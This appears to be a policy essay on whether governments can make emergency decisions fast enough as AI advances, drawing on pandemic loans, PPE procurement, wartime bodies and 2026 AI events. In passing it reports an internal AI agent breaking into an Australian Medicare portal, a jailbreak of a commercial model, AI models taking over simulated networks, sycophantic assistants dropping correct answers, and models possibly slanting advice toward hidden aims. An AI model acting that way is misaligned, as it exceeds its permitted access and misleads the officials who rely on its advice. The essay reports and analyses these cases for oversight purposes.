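Officials could compensate for bad advice if they recognised it, but they may follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call "automation bias". Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short training course could therefore make officials more likely to trust bad AI advice than if they had no training.

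Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) got a more reassuring result in the Netherlands. They gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and told some it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, including in a sample of 1,345 civil servants. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that helped tax officials falsely accuse parents of benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually wary.

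Neither experiment gave participants a queue of a thousand cases. Someone who would question a machine's advice on a single case may just approve it late in a shift, with hundreds of cases still waiting.

### More code than people could review

The clearest evidence on such queues comes from a software company where programmers submit each code change for a colleague to review before it joins the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly changes per active developer rose from 21 to 44. Because other things at the company were changing too, the paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI use is only about 46%, and some of its other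 methods give smaller effects.

The company also had more people writing code, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each. The figures below are rough calculations from the percentages that He and colleagues report.

| What happened to the change | Before, per 100 changes | After, per 310 changes |
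| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but the number of changes that no person had looked at rose ninefold. AI reviewers checked 84% of changes, up from about 19%. Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion, even though they needed no more rounds of revision.

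The share of changes that the company later undid did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because programmers should have had to undo more work if human review had been catching many serious mistakes that AI review missed. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

But people revert a change only if they notice a problem, and the measure misses code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. He and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out quality costs". Even if the share of reverted changes stays flat, the total number of mistakes rises as output grows. A software company can usually undo a bad change in minutes, but a government cannot recall a missile or give an evacuee's seat to someone else after the plane has left. A government would need stronger evidence before letting its approvals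 involve as little scrutiny.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, finds no support for the idea that AI review has eliminated the extra load at other companies. This may be because heavily loaded teams are more likely to adopt it. Only 13% of the developers surveyed used AI to decide which changes most needed their attention, which seems a missed opportunity.

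*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappears if the analysis gives each contributor equal weight. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the review rate was below 30%, but it was only about 50% before AI agents were in use. A small number of people whose work already got little review may therefore account for much of the difference.

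### The same adviser in every department

A language model can be confidently wrong. It may present a guess in the same tone as a well-known fact, whereas a good human adviser usually gives some sign of doubt. In the Copilot trial at the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary respondents had noticed the tool presenting false information as fact. Another 43% had not noticed any, but some of them may have missed it.

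Errors that all lean in one direction are worse than random ones. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants often gave users the answers they seemed to want, and could abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. Some of the people around ministers already behave this way. A more serious possibility is that a model has acquired aims its developers did not intend and slants its advice to serve those aims. Developers cannot yet reliably rule this out, and the advice is hardest to check on the questions where a minister most needs help.

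Crisis centres often catch errors by comparing reports from different departments. If ten departments all use the same model to write their reports, agreement between them is only weak evidence that the reports are correct. The departments could use different models, but governments have been moving towards a few large suppliers. Stanley told Croxton (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Britain stopped developing Redbox, its own AI assistant for civil servants, once companies offered similar tools.

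The Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil, offers models from three companies. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported two additions in August. By September, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used the portal, about 500,000 of them heavily, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). A headline by Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gives a higher figure. Staff had also built 100,000 agents to help with their work.

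All of this needs computing power, and Stanley said of his department and industry, "We don't have the capacity." A government could run short of computing power in a crisis, when companies, hospitals and other governments also want more. A second supplier helps only if it uses different data centres. Departments should also rehearse doing their most urgent work without AI, while they still have staff who remember how to do it.

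### Can approval keep up?

Optimists, including MacAskill and Moorhouse, hope that AI advice can help institutions keep pace with AI. They can point out that models improve every few months and that AI can both produce work and check it. The software company kept shipping code at three times its former rate without an obvious rise in failures. A government could have one model draft a decision, a second from another supplier look for faults, and a person read only the cases where the models disagree.

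Sceptics reply that a decision needs more than a correct answer. Someone has to persuade coalition partners, reassure allies and answer to parliament, and a minister who does not understand a decision cannot defend it. All of this takes people time, however fast the analysis is. As in Amdahl's formula, the minister's own share of the work limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

The sceptics are right about decisions such as going to war or closing schools, which people reasonably expect an elected leader to weigh. But other decisions can be legitimate without a leader personally approving each one. Civil servants already settle millions of tax and benefit claims that no minister sees, under rules that parliament has approved and with a right of appeal. AI could take on more of this kind of work if the cases are similar and the government can find and correct mistakes in time.

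How quickly a government can safely hand over such work depends on how soon it learns whether the system is reliable. The hurricane center could compare predictions with hundreds of real outcomes in the AI's first season. A ministry could similarly have a model decide past cases, and then new ones alongside officials, before letting it act on any. That test would take five years for decisions whose results take five years to appear.

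## Checking fast decisions and closing emergency bodies

Governments in a hurry also save time by skipping their own checks. Some checks can wait until after the decision, as with routine purchasing in Punjab, but others depend on records made at the time. If nobody writes down why ministers chose a supplier, officials will not be able to find out a year later.

| Safeguard | What to do with it in an emergency |
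| --- | --- |
| Written record of the decision, the reasons and any objections | Keep, but half a page on the same day is enough |
| Named accountable person | Keep |
| Assigned challenger, whose job is to look for faults in the plan | Keep, with an hour to read the papers instead of a week |
| Spending limit | Keep, starting low and raising it as evidence comes in |
| Fraud and risk assessment | Shorten to a page before launch and finish within weeks |
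| Competitive bidding | Skip for the first urgent orders, then restore |
| Checks on each applicant | Keep those a computer can do in seconds, and do the rest after payment |
| Full audit and evaluation | Move until afterwards |
| Review date and automatic expiry | Keep |

Most of the safeguards to keep take minutes or hours. The slow ones, such as a full audit, are mostly those that can wait.

### The Bounce Back loans

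Britain's finance minister announced the Bounce Back Loan scheme on 27 April 2020, and it opened a week later. Small firms could borrow up to £50,000, usually within 24 to 48 hours, and the government guaranteed the whole loan. To lend this fast, banks skipped credit checks and took firms' word for their turnover, according to the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021).

Officials saw the danger, and the business department's top civil servant objected that the scheme broke the Treasury's spending rules. The minister therefore had to order the department in writing to proceed, a procedure called a ministerial direction. This left a record and made clear who was responsible, without delaying the launch.

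Other safeguards came late. Some firms broke the rules by borrowing from several banks, and the banks had no shared way to spot this until June. By then banks had lent about £29 billion, or 61% of the final total. Officials started a full fraud assessment only in October. The government's pandemic fraud investigator, Tom Hayhoe, concludes in HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) that an earlier check for duplicate loans could alone have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of fraud and error.

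The Institute for Government's range of £3.3 billion to £7.7 billion seems to cover all fraud in the scheme, including fraud that an earlier assessment would not have stopped. Official estimates have fallen over time. The business department's figure for March 2021 was £4.9 billion, based on a sample of 1,067 loans. In 2022 the government put the loss at up to £3.3 billion, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Covid loan fraud not as bad as feared* (2022). Hayhoe gives a figure of up to £2.8 billion for fraud and error together. The government's fraud specialists think the true figure is higher, because the checks often miss firms that exaggerated their turnover.

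Most of the money lost went to firms that could not repay rather than to fraudsters. The British Business Bank's *Year 3 Evaluation of the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2025) estimates that unrecovered loans will cost between £10.4 billion and £13.1 billion. Under three sets of assumptions, it compares all the scheme's costs with the extra output of the firms that borrowed.

| How long the benefits last | Benefits (£ billion) | Costs (£ billion) | Benefit per £1 of cost |
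| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They stop after March 2022 | 14.5 | 18.6 | £0.78 |
| They fade quickly | 20.7 | 18.6 | £1.11 |
| They fade more slowly | 35.9 | 17.2 | £2.09 |

The scheme therefore probably did more good than harm, though the bank that ran it also commissioned the evaluation. The loans kept only 5.9–8.0% of borrowers from closing in the first two years, but many of the others grew faster than they would have without a loan.

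The evaluation compares the scheme with no scheme, so it does not show whether a slower one would have been better. As a rough calculation, suppose the government had waited four weeks for the duplicate check and saved £500 million. On the middle assumptions, the wait would have been worthwhile only if it reduced the scheme's benefits by less than 2.4% (£0.5 billion / £20.7 billion). The reduction would probably have been larger, because lockdown had closed many firms since late March and over half the lending took place in those four weeks. The quick launch was therefore defensible, but taking until June to add a simple check was not. The government could also have lent each firm £10,000 at once and the rest after the check. The average loan was about £31,000, so most of the money would still have been subject to the check.

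### Paying first and checking later

Delaying a check until after payment works only if there are enough staff to do it. The business department had two counter-fraud officials at the start of the pandemic. The agency that investigated serious loan fraud had received more than 2,100 reports by October 2021 and could pursue at most 50 cases a year, so pursuing them all would have taken more than 42 years.

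As a result, by late 2025 the government had recovered only £1.8 billion, or about 17%, of the estimated £10.9 billion lost to fraud and error across all pandemic spending. The tax authority, HMRC, did best. It already held data on employers and the self-employed, so its computers could block more than 65,000 suspect claims before payment. Even so, it lost an estimated 5% of the £98 billion it paid out.

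Controls can also improve between rounds of spending. After an audit, the environment ministry tightened controls on a fund for zoo animals, and estimated fraud and error fell from 15.8% to 1.68%. Autumn 2020 was a natural time to review the loan scheme in the same way, because ministers were extending it by almost five months. The worst of the rush had passed, but they relied on the same ministerial direction as in May.

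Hayhoe recommends that officials working under a direction because of fraud risk report on that risk every four months, and that departments set aside money for recovery at the start. In the UK Government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), ministers say that Treasury guidance now encourages departments to set aside this money. They accept the reporting recommendation only in part, because separate reporting rules would add complexity. Existing rules tell departments to bring such schemes back into line "at the earliest opportunity", which is easier to postpone than a fixed deadline.

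### The priority lane

In April 2020 ministers publicly appealed for protective equipment such as masks and gowns. Over 15 weeks the government received 25,000 offers, about 240 a day, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. To sort them, officials set up a high-priority lane for offers that came through ministers' offices, members of parliament, senior health staff and other officials.

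The National Audit Office's *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that about one in ten suppliers in this lane won contracts (47 of 493), compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the rest (104 of 14,892). Officials did not always record who had referred a supplier, and they put one company, PestFix, in the lane by mistake. The office's later *Investigation into the management of PPE contracts* counted 51 suppliers from the lane that won contracts. They received 115 of the 394 contracts awarded through the new emergency routes.

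These figures do not prove favouritism, since a hospital director might refer better suppliers than those who wrote in unprompted. Hayhoe found that contracts from the lane were no more likely than others to end in dispute. But Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 5 report* notes that the High Court ruled the lane unlawful. The judge held in January 2022 that it broke the duty to treat bidders equally, though the two suppliers in the case would probably have won their contracts anyway. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* identifies no cronyism or corruption in the final contracting decisions, but concludes that the lane should never have existed.

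A fairer lane could have been just as fast. Officials could have ranked offers by how useful they were instead of by who had sent them. They could have asked every supplier to state its product, quantity, safety certificates and delivery date, then looked first at large offers of whatever hospitals lacked most.

The Inquiry found that almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted, much of it because the government bought far too much. The lane was not the main reason. The health department forecast that it would need 2.15 billion items a month, twice what it used in any month of the pandemic, and ordered a year's supply plus a fifth. In March 2023 it still had enough gowns for more than eight years. A limit of three months' supply, with a review before the next order, would have let officials compare the forecast with actual use. But it would have been risky,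 because in April 2020 nobody knew that prices would soon fall.

Some mid-ranking staff questioned the volumes, and senior bankers had doubts about the loan scheme's design, but they lacked the standing to make anyone stop. Hayhoe therefore wants a "Challenge Champion" in crisis meetings, as senior as the people leading the discussion. The government accepted this only in part, saying that risk managers already play the role. The role may not work if the holder is only pretending to disagree. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people told to play devil's advocate. A chair should probably give the job to someone who already has doubts.

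### Do emergency powers outlast the emergency?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows like a ratchet. It expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not back to where it would have been without the crisis. People get used to a larger state, and laws and agencies survive. In 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a wartime law from 1917 on trading with the enemy.

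Spending figures only partly support Higgs. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. The economist Randall Holcombe examined the long-run figures in 1993 and found little sign that ratchets explained the growth of federal spending. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors. Higgs would reply that spending is the wrong measure, because he was mainly concerned with what governments have the authority to do. His claim about authority is harder to test, but the 1917 law fits it well.

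Emergency bodies also have a mixed record of closing after a crisis. The War Production Board closed within three months of Japan's surrender, but Britain's wartime identity cards lasted until 1952, because the law behind them would lapse only when the government declared the emergency over.

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, two economists who compare emergency constitutions, report in *Emergencies* (2022) that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They expected these provisions to save lives, but found that more people died in natural disasters of similar severity where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Human rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries with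 weak administrations may both write stronger emergency powers and handle disasters badly, so the powers themselves may not cause the deaths. The study also does not measure how long emergency bodies survive.

Automatic expiry helps only if renewal takes some effort. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a signature. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed in March 2022 under its two-year limit, but ministers had imposed the lockdowns in England mainly under a permanent public health law from 1984, which the limit did not cover. An expiry date should therefore apply to the powers officials actually use, and someone other than those officials should have to approve any extension.

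### Closing a body without losing its knowledge

Staff start to leave a temporary body before it closes, taking with them any knowledge they haven't written down. Hayhoe repeats a story from David Omand, a former senior official who advised ministers during a fuel shortage in the early 2000s. Ministers decided taxis were not an essential service, then reversed the decision within hours because hospitals relied on taxis to take staff home after late shifts. Omand later learned from an official history that the government had made the same mistake in 1941.

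An orderly closure has several parts.

1. Choose the successor early, and move some of the staff there along with the files.
2. Sort the unfinished work into what to complete, transfer or drop.
3. Record why people made the main choices, including the options they rejected.
4. Keep a small core of experts, with a list of former colleagues who would return.
5. Test the successor in an exercise a year later.

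HMRC's taskforce on pandemic fraud shows why emergency bodies should close on time. It recovered far more than it cost, but each of its staff brought in about £0.27 million, compared with £1.1 million for ordinary tax investigators. HMRC moved the work back into its normal teams in September 2023. The business department had no similar way to end one of its emergency measures, which stopped companies with unpaid pandemic loans from being dissolved. The measure discouraged fraud, but by late 2025 it still applied to about 180,000 companies, many of which had failed honestly.

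After the UK Vaccine Taskforce succeeded, the government kept the taskforce's functions but lost much of its expertise. In 2022 the government divided the work between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences, a unit shared by two departments. It also sold an unfinished public vaccine factory near Oxford to an American company, which soon paused the project. That November Kate Bingham, the taskforce's first chair, told members of parliament that few people in government understood vaccines or the industry.

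The government had a reasonable case for shrinking the taskforce, since many of its specialists had always meant to return to industry and there was less to buy. It also signed a ten-year agreement under which Moderna built a vaccine factory in Oxfordshire. But the factory makes mRNA vaccines, so it does not replace the taskforce's main skill, which was choosing among several technologies. The permanent expert panel that Baroness Hallett recommends would preserve some of that skill at little cost, provided its members regularly assess real products.

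### Keeping public consent

People who hold emergency authority may also get to decide when the emergency ends. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. It withdrew the power in June, but passed another law that made a future medical emergency easier to declare. Secrecy and haste can do damage even without a power grab. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* finds that failures in buying equipment undermined public confidence, which a government needs when it asks people to stay at home.

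A government can also lose consent by doing too little. The Institute for Government warns that failing to act in time quickly erodes public trust, and the Bounce Back scheme began as a response to complaints about delay. In May 1940 so many members of the governing party refused to support Neville Chamberlain's conduct of the war that he resigned. Two weeks later the same parliament took a single day to give Churchill's government sweeping control over people and property. Parliament could risk this partly because it kept meeting throughout the war and could have removed Churchill as it had Chamberlain.

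## Comparing the speed of expansion with the speed of AI

Parliament gave Churchill's government its new powers in a single day in May 1940, but building the organisations to use such powers usually takes much longer. The times below are approximate and run from the event in the first column.

| Expansion, and when the clock starts | Authority to act | Working staff | First major result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
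| War Book, from the cabinet's decision of 29 July 1914 | Same day | Already in post | Same day, after three and a half years of preparation |
| War Cabinet, from Asquith's resignation in December 1916 | 4 days | Days, since its secretary was already in place | Near-daily meetings at once, convoys after about 5 months |
| HealthCare.gov repair, from the failed launch in October 2013 | 3 weeks | Days more | 2 months, to a site that mostly worked |
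| UK Vaccine Taskforce, from Bingham's acceptance in May 2020 | Days | Weeks | 7 months, to the first injection |
| Operation Warp Speed, from its announcement in May 2020 | Same day | Weeks | 7 months, to the first authorised vaccine |
| Ministry of Munitions, from its creation in June 1915 | Weeks | More than 5,000 after 15 months | 10 months, to its first complete shell |
| UK AI taskforce, from its chair's arrival in June 2023 | At once, but without legal powers | 11 weeks, for a small team | 11 months, to its first published tests |
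| American war production, from the first commission in May 1940 | 3 years, to an office that could settle disputes | 4,000 in district offices after 27 months | 30 months, to an army programme that industry could deliver |

Governments can issue orders, commit money and assemble a small team within weeks. Training a large staff takes months or years, and leaders may take even longer to trust them. The War Production Board's district staff, for example, had little power to make decisions themselves until early 1943.

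Settling who is in charge can be the slowest step. It took a long time even for the War Cabinet, which first met after Britain had been at war for 28 months and had tried three inner committees. The table also over-represents bodies that achieved something; Test and Trace grew quickly too, but missed its main objective.

The staff figures give a rough rate of growth. Bletchley Park grew from about 200 people to nearly 9,000 in a little over five years, doubling about once a year. The Ministry of Munitions grew from 5,000 to 12,000 in about ten months, which means it doubled every eight months if both counts cover the same kinds of staff. The number of decisions probably grew more slowly than the staff, because larger staffs spend more of their time coordinating.

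### A century of technology in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, think that AI could make even the fastest of these expansions too slow. Their argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has five steps.

1. AI's research effort is growing much faster than people's. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the models' efficiency about tenfold, which together make 25-fold.
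2. Once AI can do research as well as people, this growth would produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In a simple model, that requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario still has AI research effort growing ten million-fold.
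3. The new technology would force governments to make large decisions that are hard to reverse, for example about new weapons, the legal rights of AI systems and who may claim resources in space.
4. People would not think, learn or negotiate any faster, and elections and terms of office would keep to their usual timetables.
5. Leaders would therefore have less time for each decision and would make more serious mistakes.

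To illustrate the fourth step, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving when it did, but in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, happening ten times faster. Its 13 days become 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the talks, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

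Robert Kennedy's judgement is plausible, since many advisers first favoured an air strike, and the president chose a naval blockade only after several days of argument. But the compressed crisis combines two effects that may not occur together, more frequent crises and shorter ones. Ten times as much new technology each year might cause ten times as many crises without shortening any of them. In 1962 the time available depended largely on how soon the Soviet missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire. AI shortens a crisis only if it speeds up the threat, as it can with a cyberattack, whereas a dispute over mining rights on an asteroid could still take years.

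More crises of the usual length would still be a serious problem, because the same few leaders would have to handle several at once. A weaker form of the conclusion therefore holds if the second step is right. That step is the least certain, because it depends on how much clever planning can make up for slow experiments, and nobody has had enough AI researchers to find out.

### Slow adoption and better advice

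The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and reorganising around those products, and they see reorganising as the slow part. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Organisations adopt AI even more cautiously where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals. On this view, governments would have years to see most changes coming.

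This argument works for hospitals but is weak for criminal hackers, who don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce to use a new model. Governments have to respond to the fastest users of AI, but ministries are among the slow ones, so slow adoption could widen the gap between them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before attackers discover them. The repairs help only where somebody installs them, and many organisations are slow to do so.

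MacAskill and Moorhouse have some hope that AI advice will help governments make decisions. They want governments to change their purchasing and secrecy rules early, so that officials doing sensitive work can use the best models when it matters. But they also argue that some decisions cannot wait until AI advisers improve. For example, two rival countries might agree to share the benefits of very advanced AI while neither knows which will build it first, but once one of them has built it, that country would have little reason to agree.

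### What demand looked like in 2026

Nobody publishes a count of the AI-related decisions that reach ministers, so the evidence on demand comes from earlier stages of the process. The best figures are for cyberattacks. Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month in the spring, or under 7 a day, and 52 a day in the first half of October, according to Nippon.com. That is about an eightfold increase.

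An eightfold rise in about six months is three doublings, or an average of one every two months, but most of the rise came in October. It could partly reverse if organisations fix the flaws that attackers were using. The link to AI is inferred from the timing and style of the attacks. Most of the reports will have gone to the regulator's staff rather than to ministers, though a regulator with eight times as many cases may well ask ministers for money or new powers.

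Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute measure what attackers could do, rather than what they have done. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, so a real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But AI models took only eight months to go from the easiest of these networks to the hardest, which is less time than the Ministry of Munitions took to deliver a shell.

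### Switching off two models

The American government showed in June that it could act on AI within hours. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic put its Fable 5 model on general sale, the company received an order from the Commerce Department under export-control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

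The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. It said that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and that other public models could also find them. Anthropic had an interest in playing the danger down, but the government has not published evidence that contradicts its account. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the controls.

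A quick halt can be sensible when officials don't yet understand a threat, because they can lift it later but can't undo a successful attack. But unlike a stock exchange's circuit breaker, this halt had no trigger published in advance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc" kind of licensing and suggests that the administration was pursuing a quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out how.

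A published rule would also save the government time, because officials would not have to argue about each new model from scratch. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as case-by-case interventions. The government then wrote a framework for reviewing new models and reportedly finished it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But it kept the text secret. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered.

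### Ninety-two days to reach the prime minister's office

In Australia, almost all of the delay came before anyone in government knew they had a decision to make. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

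| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI finds the breach in a review of past agent runs | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The government was responsible for only nine of the 92 days, but it lost some of those to routine delays. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which the agency's security staff checked once a day, and they saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. A weekend followed, and they confirmed the flaw on the fifth day. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard no earlier than the prime minister's office did.

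The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised. If the agent had been stealing patients' records, a faster cabinet would have made little difference, because the government did not know about the breach for 83 days. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI noticing the breach and the government learning of it, but not the 54 days OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done.

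### New bodies in Washington and London

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed an accord on the safety of very advanced AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump has called it "morally binding". Within days the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

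The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its first meeting commissioned a study of AI risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the task force agreed its first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first review by an independent committee of its board. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

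Three months from an accord to working auditors would be quick compared with the cases in the table. But the task force's authority is weak, because the accord gives it no penalty to impose if a company misses a deadline. Unlike Operation Warp Speed, it also has no single goal that an outsider could measure. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a cabinet divided between officials who want some oversight and others who fear slowing the companies down. Like the American production boards of 1940 and 1941, the task force may spend much of its time finding out what it is allowed to decide.

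Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, defends the lack of legislation by arguing that rigid rules for AI would soon be out of date. He also thinks that securities law will give force to audits and reports to boards. Rules that name particular techniques or test scores would indeed date quickly, but a law can set who must report what, to whom and how soon, and leave the technical details to a document that officials revise every few months. The task force is already building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks, which could be its most useful product. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but only with the government's help.

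Britain chose to set up a cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced it on 30 November, just after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had shown how exposed the government was. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He ordered an investigation, a review of lessons for other departments and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences.

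The committee can settle disputes between departments, which the AI Security Institute cannot, and Burnham, who chairs it, will not need to ask anyone for authority. But it adds to his already heavy workload, and it could delay decisions if it meets only when he is free. It is also supposed to promote AI as well as manage the risks. A bill before parliament would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It does not yet cover the government's own services, although one of them had just been attacked. Ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

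### If demand doubles every four months

A simple calculation shows what such measures would have to achieve. Suppose that 50 AI-related matters a month need a government's decision and that it can settle 100. Demand then doubles every four months, which is slower than the rise in Japan's reports, and capacity every nine, which is close to the pace at which the Ministry of Munitions grew. After a year,

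demand has grown 2^(12/4) = 8 times, to 400 a month

capacity has grown 2^(12/9) = 2.5 times, to about 250 a month

The government started with twice the capacity it needed, so it falls behind once demand has doubled one more time than capacity has. That takes

1 / (1/4 − 1/9) = 7.2 months

The other rows in the table change one assumption at a time.

| Change | Demand after a year | Capacity after a year | Government falls behind after |
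| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 250 | 7 months |
| Rules agreed beforehand settle half of all matters | 200 | 250 | 14 months |
| Capacity doubles every six months | 400 | 400 | 12 months |
| Slower AI development, so demand doubles every six months | 200 | 250 | 18 months |
| Much slower AI development, so demand doubles every nine months | 126 | 250 | Never |

Rules that settle half of all matters would let the government keep up for about seven months longer, and settling half of the remainder would add seven more. Such rules don't change whether demand or capacity grows faster, but slowing the growth of demand does. With the first set of rules in place and demand doubling every six months, the government would keep up for three years. Doubling capacity every six months, which is faster than Bletchley Park or the Ministry of Munitions managed, would add only five months by itself.

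The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any date in them, because the starting figures are invented and real demand will not follow a smooth curve. Demand could level off as organisations repair their systems, or jump when a new model comes out. Delays would also begin before the seventh month, since queues lengthen well before a decision-maker reaches full capacity.

A short rule could cover cases like the Medicare breach. A company whose agent breaks into a government system would have 24 hours from finding out to phone a desk staffed day and night. The agency would take the system offline without asking for approval, and the minister would be told the same day. Only unusual cases, such as those involving stolen records or a foreign government, would need a decision from senior leaders.

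Larger steps need a trigger that people can agree on. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that an "intelligence explosion" has begun once AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Somebody would have to measure that share, and the figures belong to AI companies. The planners of 1911 had the same difficulty with "strained relations" and left the cabinet to judge when the term applied.

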